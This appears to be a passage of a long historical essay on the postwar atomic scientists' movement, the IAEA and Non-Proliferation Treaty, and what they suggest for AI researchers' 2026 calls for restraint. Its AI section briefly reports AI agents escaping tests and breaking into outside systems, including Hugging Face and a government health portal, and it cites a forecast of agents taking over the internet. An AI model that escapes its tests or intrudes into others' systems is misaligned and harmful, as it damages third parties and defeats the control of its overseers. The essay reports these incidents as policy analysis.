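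But the word can suggest more certainty than the evidence allows. Zaidi and Dafoe say that the causes were connected, and that the underlying strategic problem led to much of the confusion and weak support. Easing that problem might therefore have weakened the other causes too. The conclusion also applies best to complete systems of control. Neither government seriously tried a smaller bargain in 1946, such as a halt to tests or a temporary freeze on production. Lindsay's talk with Sobolev suggests that a freeze would not have been enough, but it is only one conversation.

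Zaidi and Dafoe caution against drawing lessons from the outcome, because the episode is a single case and one large shock to the people making decisions could have changed how it ended. They recommend studying how officials formed their beliefs and reacted to events along the way. This is in slight tension with the claim that failure had more causes than it needed, but both can be true if only a large shock, such as Stalin's death, could have made a difference.

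They also warn that their account depends mostly on American evidence. The cables from Stalin's files help, but most date from the last three months of 1946 and concern what his diplomats should say at the United Nations. The cables do not show him considering what he might accept in exchange for stopping his own bomb program.

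## What became of the movement and what it achieved

The scientists' movement began to shrink in the autumn of 1946, while Baruch was still negotiating. According to Drueding, the Federation of American Scientists owed $10,000 by September, a heavy debt for an organization that had spent only about $23,000 since January. Einstein's Emergency Committee had plenty of money but would have lost its tax exemption by paying for lobbying, so the Federation survived on last-minute donations from members. In December, the Federation set up a separate educational body, the Association of Scientists for Atomic Education, which could accept the Emergency Committee's money and started with $13,600.

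### Disagreement and departures

The scientists also no longer agreed on what to ask for. Some now thought only a full world government would be enough, while others wanted to be patient with the United Nations. Urey considered a "limited world government" of countries willing to give up some sovereignty to defend themselves against totalitarianism, which in practice meant an alliance against the Soviet Union. Edward Teller, outside the movement, argued that if international control was unattainable, atomic scientists had a duty to keep the country prepared for war.

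In early 1947, Oppenheimer told Frederick Osborn, who had taken over the American seat on the UNAEC, that the United States should withdraw from the talks, but Osborn kept negotiating. Osborn testified in 1954 that Oppenheimer had not expected the Soviets to open their country and had feared that further bargaining would draw the Americans into an agreement too weak to protect them.

That May, Oppenheimer wrote to Higinbotham that the Federation could be useful only if its members stopped acting as "prophets of doom coming out of the desert" and became specialist advisers. This was easy for Oppenheimer to say because he chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee and officials asked for his opinion, but most members of the Federation had no such access.

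In May 1948, Harold Oram, the Emergency Committee's fundraiser, reported that at least 15,000 Americans had given it money, but he recommended that it stop fundraising because its members could not agree on a position to present to donors. Only eight of the twelve members had signed its latest statement, which called for little more than education and continued faith in the United Nations. The committee stopped raising money in June and dissolved in 1951. Without the committee's support, the new educational association closed, and the National Committee on Atomic Information lost most of its income.

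Many members had meanwhile gone back to research. Drueding cites Alice Kimball Smith's explanation that they had lost hope in the United Nations and found the Cold War more bearable than they had feared. The government also hired many scientists as advisers, which gave them a less public way to be heard. Higinbotham went to Brookhaven, a new government-funded laboratory on Long Island, where he built one of the first video games in 1958.

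### Loyalty investigations

Drueding adds fear to Smith's explanation. In the summer of 1946, Representative J. Parnell Thomas of New Jersey tried to stop the McMahon bill by reading the House a report on the scientists at Oak Ridge. The report came from the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which looked for communist influence in American life. Some of the report's charges were false, and others were true but harmless, such as that the scientists favored world government and corresponded with people abroad.

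In a memo of July 18, Higinbotham worried about FBI surveillance and feared that such attacks could destroy the Federation. On July 26, according to an informer's report, two Federation members told the Attorney General that communists were trying to take over the organization. Their names are blacked out in the report, but the historian Jessica Wang believes the two members were Higinbotham and his colleague Joseph Rush. On July 28, the National Committee on Atomic Information fired its director, Daniel Melcher, whom some scientists accused of following the Communist Party line. Thirteen of the committee's fourteen staff members resigned. The firing and resignations badly damaged the committee, which was the movement's main link to churches, unions and women's groups.

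Edward Condon faced the most public attack. He had become director of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, and Thomas had become chairman of the Un-American Activities Committee. On March 1, 1948, the committee called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security." Wang (2001), in *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*, found that the committee accused him of no specific wrongdoing. It relied on his acquaintances, his support for scientific exchange with the Soviet Union and his pending security clearance, which was held up by a routine backlog. It also quoted an FBI letter saying that Condon had been in contact with an alleged spy, but left out the next sentence, which said that nothing connected their contacts with spying.

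Scientists defended Condon better than they had defended Melcher. The Federation, the American Physical Society and the National Academy of Sciences all supported him, and about 150 scientists, including nine Nobel laureates, endorsed a dinner in his honor. The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman warned that such attacks would make reputable scientists reluctant to work for the government. In July, the Atomic Energy Commission's five members reviewed two FBI investigations and announced that they had "no question whatever" about Condon's loyalty, as Physics Today's *Condon Cleared* (1948) reported. Truman appeared on stage with him in September, and Thomas later went to prison for padding his payroll.

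The accusations nevertheless followed Condon for years. He left the Bureau in 1951 for a job at Corning Glass Works, and in 1952 the committee questioned him for six hours about mostly old charges. The Navy cleared him for a classified project in 1954, then revoked the clearance four months later after a newspaper reported it. He gave up and looked for a university post. New York University withdrew an offer amid rumors that hiring him would cost it federal money.

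Less famous scientists had fewer defenders. John Mauchly, who had helped design one of the first electronic computers, lost his security clearance in January 1950. Someone claimed to have seen his name on a petition for civilian control of atomic energy, which had been law for more than three years by then.

Szilard risked prosecution in late 1947 by publishing *To Stalin*, an open letter in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In it, he urged Stalin to speak to the American people by radio, perhaps once a month, to describe a complete postwar settlement and invite the American president to address the Soviet people in return. Szilard had first asked the Attorney General for permission to send the letter privately, because the Logan Act of 1799 forbids citizens to conduct unauthorized diplomacy with foreign governments. He did not get permission, so he published it. Zaidi and Dafoe report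 that the Justice Department considered prosecuting him in early 1948. It never prosecuted him, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conducting Foreign Relations Without Authority*, there appear to have been no prosecutions under the act in more than two hundred years.

In 1950, the FBI opened an investigation of Einstein that produced more than 1,500 pages of files but no charges. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, had earlier passed the White House an informant's claim that a Soviet spy ring in Washington included Condon, Henry Wallace and Dean Acheson. The informant thought the Senate's atomic energy hearings were a scheme to get information to Moscow.

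These cases came too late to explain the failure of international control, and the Federation's debts and disagreements predated most of them. But they made political work dangerous for physicists whose jobs required a clearance. Avoiding the movement did not protect Oppenheimer, whose clearance the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew in 1954.

### Political innocence and technical forecasts

Many officials thought the scientists were loyal but naive. After meeting some of them in August 1946, George Kennan wrote that he "felt like one who shatters the pure ideals of tender youth." The State Department later said that Einstein, who had popularized the fourth dimension, could think in only two when it came to world government.

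Kennan had argued since February that Soviet hostility came from the Soviet system itself and that American goodwill would not remove it. Evidence from Soviet archives mostly supports him. Zaidi and Dafoe also find that the scientists were slow to react to events in Washington and had no effective response to either the Canadian spy scandal or Baruch's appointment.

Their technical forecasts were much better. In his March 1945 memorandum, excerpted in the Bulletin with his letter to Stalin, Szilard predicted that dropping the first bomb on Japan would start an arms race. He thought the Soviet Union might not build on an industrial scale before then, and Stalin ordered it to do so two weeks after Hiroshima. Nobody in Washington called Groves naive, although his estimate of how long Soviet industry would need to build a bomb was off by some fifteen years.

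Szilard's political proposals were less realistic. He thought that if countries kept their own atomic power plants, American and British agents would need to enter any Soviet factory and secretly employ Soviet civilians as informants. He recognized that the Soviets would demand the same rights in America and that Congress might refuse.

The Emergency Committee issued a flier listing six points "accepted by all atomic scientists," but Drueding considers only three of them technical: that bombs were cheap and becoming more destructive, that there was no defense against them, and that there was no secret. Those three have held up well. The committee also stated that the next war would be fought with atomic bombs and would destroy civilization, but the United States did not use its bombs when it went to war in Korea in 1950.

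By 1948, some members wanted to separate facts from opinions, and four of them proposed that the educational association label every public statement as scientific fact, a matter in dispute or an individual's opinion. Drueding treats the proposal as a retreat under political pressure, and it probably was. The labels would also have answered Teller's 1945 objection that world control was a political conclusion.

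### What the scientists changed

The movement had most influence on domestic law and least on diplomacy.

| Outcome | The scientists' part | What would probably have happened without them |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat of the May–Johnson Bill | They caused it, with help from Vandenberg and officials in the administration | Congress would have passed the bill, perhaps with amendments |
| Civilian control under the McMahon Act | They shaped it, and Condon helped draft the bill | Congress would have given military officers a larger role |
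| Secrecy rules in the McMahon Act | They opposed them and lost | Congress would have passed strict rules anyway |
| American offer of negotiations, November 1945 | Bush drafted it, and the movement made it easier to defend | Much the same offer, since Attlee was pressing for a decision |
| The Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Oppenheimer supplied its central idea | Officials would have proposed a treaty with inspectors |
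| Public belief that the monopoly would end | They reinforced it | Most people already believed it in October 1945 |
| Failure of international control | They could not prevent it | The same |

The movement's clearest influence was on the May–Johnson Bill, which stalled after the scientists protested, even though the War Department, Truman and most of the government's senior scientific advisers had supported it at first. Civilian control did little to slow the arms race, however. The American stockpile grew from about nine bombs in mid-1946 to roughly 170 by the end of 1949, and almost all of that growth came under the civilian commission.

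Credit for the Acheson–Lilienthal Report is harder to assign. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Oppenheimer brought many of the movement's ideas into it, but some of them were older than the movement. The Bulletin claimed that Szilard's memorandum was the first to suggest denaturing, and he wrote it five months before the first association was founded. Individual scientists therefore deserve more credit for the report than the movement does.

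### The organizations that survived

The Federation of American Scientists still exists and has widened its work to subjects such as new diseases and anti-satellite weapons. The Bulletin also survived, and money from the Emergency Committee's last appeal helped keep it going. In June 1947, it put a clock on its cover with the hands at seven minutes to midnight, to show how close the editors thought the world was to catastrophe. After the first Soviet test, they moved the hands to three minutes to midnight. The Doomsday Clock, as people now call it, is probably the movement's best-known legacy.

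In his letter to Stalin, Szilard had complained that Americans and Russians who did not represent their governments had no way to exchange ideas. In July 1957, the philosopher Bertrand Russell invited scientists from both sides to meet at Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Szilard (1957) counted twenty-two scientists there, all guests of the businessman Cyrus Eaton. He refused to sign their statement because he thought it made a misleading case for ending bomb tests, but he called the meeting "a very important experiment." In a letter held by the UC San Diego Library, he named Eugene Rabinowitch, the Bulletin's editor, as a member of the committee that would continue the work.

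The Pugwash conferences became a regular, informal channel between East and West. In 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left Los Alamos before the war ended. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, credit the political scientist Matthew Evangelista with showing that the conferences helped prepare two treaties, the 1972 limits on missile defenses and the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles. They also warn that the influence of private talks is hard to measure, especially while many documents remain classified. Some critics have called the participants unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy.

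Pugwash had a great advantage over the 1946 campaign because Soviet scientists took part. They needed their government's approval to attend, so they were never as independent as Szilard had wanted, but this also meant they could report what they heard to people in power.

### The agency of 1957 and the treaty of 1970

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, after both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested thermonuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. It promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and guards against the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, as the proposed Atomic Development Authority would have done. Henry Smyth, who had written the official account of the Manhattan Project, represented the United States at the agency from 1961 to 1970.

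The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gave the agency much more to inspect. Countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty also commits countries that have nuclear weapons to negotiate toward disarmament, but it sets no date for disarmament.

| Subject | American plan of 1946 | The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
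|---|---|---|
| Who may have bombs | Nobody, once control is working | Five countries that tested one before 1967 |
| Who runs plants that make bomb material | An international authority | Governments and companies |
| The inspectors' main job | Watching for any mine or plant outside the authority's hands | Checking that material in declared plants stays in peaceful use |
| Response to a violation | Penalties that no country can veto | A report to the Security Council, where the veto applies |
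| Leaving | A government would have to seize the plants | Three months' notice |

The later IAEA system gives much less warning. Barnard and his colleagues thought a country that seized the authority's plants would need a year or more to build an important arsenal. The IAEA assumes that a country with plutonium metal could turn it into bomb parts in seven to ten days, and it aims to detect the loss of enough for one bomb within a month.

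Those consultants had said that inspecting nationally owned plants offered no prospect of security, and North Korea bore out their fears. It made plutonium in its own reactor, expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Elsewhere, inspection has worked better than they expected. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

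By the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They could agree on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it did not limit their own arsenals. The treaty therefore did not stop the arms race between them, which the scientists of 1946 had wanted to prevent. The combined American and Soviet stockpile kept growing after 1970 and exceeded 60,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

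## AI researchers who warn governments, compared with the atomic scientists

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has become a common model for people who want an international body to oversee artificial intelligence (AI). AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as two industry leaders who have pointed to it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent agency for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

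Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, has likened himself to Leo Szilard and tells his employees to read *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, according to a September 2026 analysis in *Foreign Affairs*. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarized the analysis in Romanian.

Whether AI researchers resemble the atomic scientists is a separate question from whether AI could be controlled like atomic energy. Nuclear inspection could be a poor model for AI even if AI researchers are in much the same political position as the scientists of 1945.

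### What people infer from the comparison

Zaidi and Dafoe chose atomic energy over aviation, chemical weapons and the internet because governments took the bomb seriously from the start, many people thought it threatened human survival, and countries raced to build it. The technology also rested on complex, fast-changing science, and its effects were uncertain. They infer that plans that would normally look extreme can become official policy, and that technical experts can shape them. But they also list eleven ways the bomb or its period differs from AI today. Many other scholars have looked to the same case, and Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field.

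People who want faster AI development also use the comparison. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI first, and the following year the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." Gibbons (2026) cites both in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting American policy. She wants the government to have time to deal with the dangers. She does find the comparison useful on one point, the risk of leaving huge decisions to individuals. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model (the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT) that other people might use to harm millions.

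The *Foreign Affairs* analysis is more critical. As Digi24 reports it, the analysis treats nuclear history as a useful starting point but not a ready-made design, partly because the nuclear record is less impressive than its admirers think. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programs under American pressure, while Sweden and Switzerland dropped theirs because of the cost. Avoiding nuclear war also took luck, above all in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. AI Frontiers argues that policy should not start from the nuclear analogy because AI, as a general-purpose technology, is too different from nuclear technology.

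Most of this criticism concerns the inspection system that began in 1957, which the atomic scientists did not design and which never restrained the two leading powers. The criticism is a good answer to Altman and Hassabis but a weaker one to Amodei's comparison of himself with Szilard.

### The appeals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." "Frontier" is the industry's term for the most advanced models. The atomic scientists' federation had about as many members in November 1945, but it included most of the scientific workers on the bomb. Many thousands of the AI companies' employees did not sign the letter.

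The same month, over a dozen Nobel laureates signed a declaration in Rome warning that combining AI and nuclear weapons was eroding human control over decisions about survival (Diaz-Maurin, 2026, *AI for peace*, in the Bulletin).

The companies were also reporting alarming incidents. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its records and found that its models had escaped three times and attacked the systems of companies unconnected to the tests. In the commentary *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, asks why an industry that compares its products to nuclear material remains almost unregulated.

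On September 12, Amodei published a long essay calling for slower AI development. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* lists his main proposals: independent safety evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among the leading developers, and more international cooperation. He did not ask anyone to stop. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, supported him.

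Amodei also predicted that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet unless researchers slowed down. The forecast has a date, like the atomic scientists' estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, so people can check at least part of it by September 2027. Other warnings that month are harder to check. Anthropic's head of alignment science, who works on making AI systems behave as people intend, put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 percent. *We're all going to die?*, an essay on international relations theory, points out that such figures express personal confidence, not measured odds.

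The employees' letter resembles the associations of 1945, since rank-and-file technical staff organized it around a public demand. Amodei is closer to Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who warned Stimson about an arms race while managing the American bomb program, than to Szilard, who had no comparable management role.

### How the two governments answered

Donald Trump played down the idea of a slowdown the next day, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins." China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering," and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). China had some reason to object, because Amodei's essay also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and asked the United States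 to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

After Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington in late September, the White House nevertheless announced that the two governments had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

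On November 19, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Xi also said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported.

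Trump and Xi used the direct approach that Stimson had recommended in September 1945 and that Truman did not take, but they have asked much less of each other than Baruch and Gromyko did. As Bessent described it, the Shenzhen agreement is a promise about how armies will use AI and does not limit what either country may develop. He mentioned no way to check that either side keeps its word. Barnard and colleagues had rejected this kind of promise for atomic weapons.

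Some American politicians want more. Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley who hopes to run for president, has called for an AI treaty with inspections, modeled on the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, according to Rim Country Gazette's *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026). Voters may be moving in his direction. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) suggests that AI arguably helped Democrats make large gains in the November elections, but it links those gains to skepticism about data centers (the huge buildings of chips that run AI), a more local concern than human extinction.

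### Employers and money

The scientists of 1945 had built the bomb for the U.S. government, which was its sole owner. If they could persuade the president and two-thirds of the Senate, the United States could stop making bombs. AI researchers mostly work for private companies, several of which are competing to build the most advanced systems, so a government that agreed with the researchers would still have to restrain their employers. Zaidi and Dafoe expected the private sector to keep advancing the science whatever governments did.

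Private ownership also gives a few of the people issuing warnings a power that Szilard lacked. Amodei can delay an Anthropic model without the government's permission. But a company that slows down alone falls behind, and The Nation observes that AI companies make this argument for outside regulation. Daalder calls it a paradox that the people who understand AI best are the most frightened of it, yet are building it as fast as they can for fear that someone else will build it first. Many Manhattan Project scientists had similarly feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Germany's defeat in May 1945 removed that reason for their work, but no comparable event is in prospect for the AI companies.

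Some worried experts even join the AI companies. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, left his university in 2026 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. The year before, he had co-written a paper on the ways AI might kill most or all of humanity. Joseph Rotblat, by contrast, left Los Alamos because of his doubts about the bomb.

The AI researchers have profited far more from their work than the atomic scientists did. The government paid Szilard about $15,000 in 1943 for the patents he claimed on the chain reaction, and most of his colleagues just drew salaries. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, ten weeks after Amodei's essay. He and his six co-founders own about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant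 Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that they also sold more than 23 million shares. At $83 each, those shares were worth about $1.9 billion, around 1 percent of what the founders held. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) predicted that the sale would make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper.

This money affects how people hear the warnings, but it does not settle whether the warnings are sincere. A slowdown could cost AI companies and their suppliers a great deal, and shares in several chipmakers fell by as much as 7 percent after Amodei's call, according to an NDTV Profit headline. This suggests he was speaking against his own interest. But strict rules could also protect the leading companies, and warning that a product might endanger the world makes it sound powerful. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that AI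 could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, but this is weak evidence of alarm because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus.

Open research under civilian control would have suited the atomic scientists' careers, but nobody could accuse them of having a financial stake in the bomb. Their opponents mostly called them naive or disloyal. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* makes greed central to its attack on the AI companies, yet it argues that people exaggerate the differences between the nuclear and AI arms races. It concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have real influence over what they build and are therefore responsible for it.

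### Secrecy and visible harm

Before August 1945, the Army decided what scientists could say and to whom. AI researchers have published much of their science, and anyone can try the products. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore described AI in 2021 as more public and more international than atomic energy had been. That is still true of the products, but outsiders know much less about unreleased models and private tests. Anthropic discovered its own models' escapes only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Governments and the public depend on the companies for some of the best evidence of danger, which is one reason Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies.

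The atomic scientists never had to prove that their technology could kill people. According to Digi24's account of the *Foreign Affairs* analysis, the lack of any AI equivalent of Hiroshima is a serious obstacle to action, because recent incidents are remote from most people's lives and have not done large-scale damage. Such incidents are becoming less remote, though they are still far less destructive than the bombing of a city. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* reports that news broke in September that an OpenAI model had hacked into the Australian government's Medicare portal.

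Hiroshima helped the scientists' cause less than this argument implies. Half of the Americans in Eberhart's 1946 surveys were not at all worried about the bomb. Common Dreams reports that three-quarters of Americans now fear that AI is taking them toward a precipice. The two figures come from different questions, but AI researchers do not seem to face a more complacent public than the atomic scientists did.

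AI researchers face a far bigger industry than the atomic scientists did. Atomic power had no customers in 1946, so strict control would have put almost nobody out of business. Anthropic alone took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU, and it has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing. Like Bohr in 1944, the AI researchers are warning about a disaster that has not happened, but businesses already rely on the technology.

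### Chips, models and uranium

The 1946 plan depended on controlling uranium, but a trained AI model is a computer file, and copying it leaves the original in place. No inspector could account for every copy the way Franck's group had hoped to account for every pound of uranium.

Advanced chips are a better candidate for control because they are physical objects, only a few factories can make them, and the largest data centers use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed an agreement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty under which only countries with adequate regulation at home could have powerful chips, according to Digi24.

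The American attempt to limit China's access to chips shows how this could go wrong. Chinese users can rent computing power in data centers abroad, which the November rules tried to restrict. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, or training new models on their answers to pick up their abilities. China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. Neither method requires a chip to cross a border, whereas the Soviet Union could not have rented a plutonium reactor in another country.

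The purpose of a chip is also harder to judge than that of a uranium mine. The same chips can train a model that designs medicines or one that attacks computer networks, so a list of dangerous activities like the one in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report would be hard to draw up. The nearest thing to denaturing is training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy of the model can try to undo that training.

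Inspecting AI systems would raise a problem similar to one from 1946. Soviet leaders then had reason to fear that inspectors would reveal bombing targets. An AI company or government might fear that inspectors with enough access to judge a model could also steal it.

### Why rivals distrust a call for restraint

The closest resemblance to 1946 is the reaction abroad. Homeland Security News Wire compares the Soviet view of the Baruch Plan with China's view of the calls for a slowdown, because each government saw an attempt to preserve an American lead. Molotov accused the United States of trying to keep an atomic monopoly, and in September 2026 China's commerce ministry similarly accused it of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry." Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that Beijing would wonder what cooperation on safety could mean while the United States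 was restricting China's access to computing power. Henry Wallace had made much the same point about asking the Soviets to show both their cards.

One large difference should in principle make a bargain easier today. China already has powerful AI models, which by some measures are as capable as the American ones, according to the Los Angeles Times. A freeze would therefore leave China slightly behind, whereas it would have left Stalin with no bomb. Another large difference makes a bargain less likely. In 1946 the American government was offering to give up its weapon eventually, under a detailed plan. In 2026 the offer of restraint came from the head of a company, and his government wanted to keep its lead, which Bessent called the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

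Kluth explains in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* that neither country slows down because the leader sees no need to and the follower thinks it can't, even though both would be safer if they slowed down. He recalls Oppenheimer's comparison of the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. Kluth thinks the image may be too hopeful for AI, because the superpowers eventually reached a stable balance.

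Such a balance may be harder to find with AI. Once a country can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level of AI at which a country could decide it had enough. *We're all going to die?* also doubts that threats of retaliation, which work on governments, would work on terrorist groups or on AI itself.

### How far the parallel goes

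The case for the parallel is political and does not depend on AI resembling uranium. In both periods, people who had built a technology warned their own government about it while their country was ahead, and asked for limits that would also bind a rival. Each time, the government feared the rival more than the technology. The Nation noticed this about the bomb in 1945 and now finds the same fear among companies as well as countries.

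This description doesn't fit every dangerous invention, because large groups of insiders rarely ask governments to restrain their own field. Fritz Haber, the chemist who led Germany's work on poison gas in the First World War, continued to defend the weapon after the war.

The best argument against the parallel is that the dangers differ. The Nation points out that throughout the Cold War someone had to give the order to use the bomb, and that on a few important occasions someone refused. Many AI researchers, however, fear systems that act against the wishes of the people who run them. If that happened, the country that won the AI race might be no safer than the one that lost.

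This difference could help the researchers. Stalin had a good reason to want the bomb, because it would protect him from a country that already had one. A government that believed its own AI might escape its control would have much less reason to hurry, and two governments that both believed this would share an interest that Truman and Stalin never had. But they would have to believe it before any AI had escaped, on the word of people whose companies are still building the systems. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he does not believe it.

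### Asilomar and the interwar bomber

Two other episodes could be considered the closest precedent. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new method of joining genes from different organisms. They feared the experiments might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of such research, turned their approach into rules for the laboratories it funded. It relaxed the rules within a few years, when the feared accidents had not occurred.

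The 1975 Asilomar conference resembles the AI case more closely than the bomb does in one respect, because the biologists acted on a danger that nobody had yet seen. They also got what they asked for. AI researchers know the example well, and in 2017 a group of them met at Asilomar to agree on principles for their own field. But the biologists had an easier task. Most worked in universities and had no products to sell, so they could stop for several months without losing a market. They also limited the agenda to laboratory accidents and left out weapons. The conference showed that researchers could agree to limit one another's work, but it didn't test whether they could restrain rival states. Soviet scientists attended while their government was starting a large secret program to make weapons with the new biology.

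Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the next best analogy after the bomb may be the attempt to control aviation between the world wars. Governments feared that a country could quickly turn its airliners into bombers. In 1932, the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through," thirteen years before the scientists at Los Alamos adopted their slogan "no defense." Also in 1932, at a disarmament conference in Geneva, France proposed putting heavy bombers at the disposal of the League of Nations and placing civil aviation under international control. The conference failed after Germany walked out in October 1933. In 1944, Australia and New Zealand revived part of the idea by proposing international ownership of the airlines on the world's main routes, but other governments rejected the proposal.

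Aircraft resembled AI much more than atomic bombs did. Private companies in many countries built them, they already had paying customers, and nobody could draw a firm line between civilian and military aircraft. However, politicians and peace campaigners led the effort to control them, and the engineers who designed them had no movement comparable to the atomic scientists'.

| Feature | Atomic scientists, 1945–1947 | Asilomar, 1974–1976 | Aviation, 1920s–1944 | AI, 2026 |
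|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the warning | People who had built the bomb | Biologists who did the experiments | Mostly politicians and campaigners | Employees and heads of AI companies |
| Who controlled the technology | One government | Universities and research institutes | Companies and air forces in many countries | Several companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Harm people had seen | Two destroyed cities | None | Air raids in the First World War and later conflicts | Break-ins by AI agents |
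| Commercial use | None yet | None yet | Growing airlines | Very large |
| What inspectors could count | Uranium, mines and plants | Laboratories | Aircraft and factories | Chips and data centers, but not copies of models |
| Result | Civilian control at home, no international agreement | Safety rules within two years | No international control | Talks between the United States and China, no agreed limits on development by late November |

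The atomic scientists are the closest precedent for AI researchers' campaign to warn governments, because neither of the other episodes combined warnings from insiders with a contest between great powers. They are a much weaker guide to how control of AI might work. Anyone designing an inspection system would learn more from the case of the airliner, a profitable machine that many companies made and that its owners could convert to military use. Amodei's proposal that the leading developers coordinate their pace has more in common with Berg's letter, which asked colleagues to postpone experiments, than with anything the atomic scientists tried. Amodei, however, is asking competitors to postpone products.
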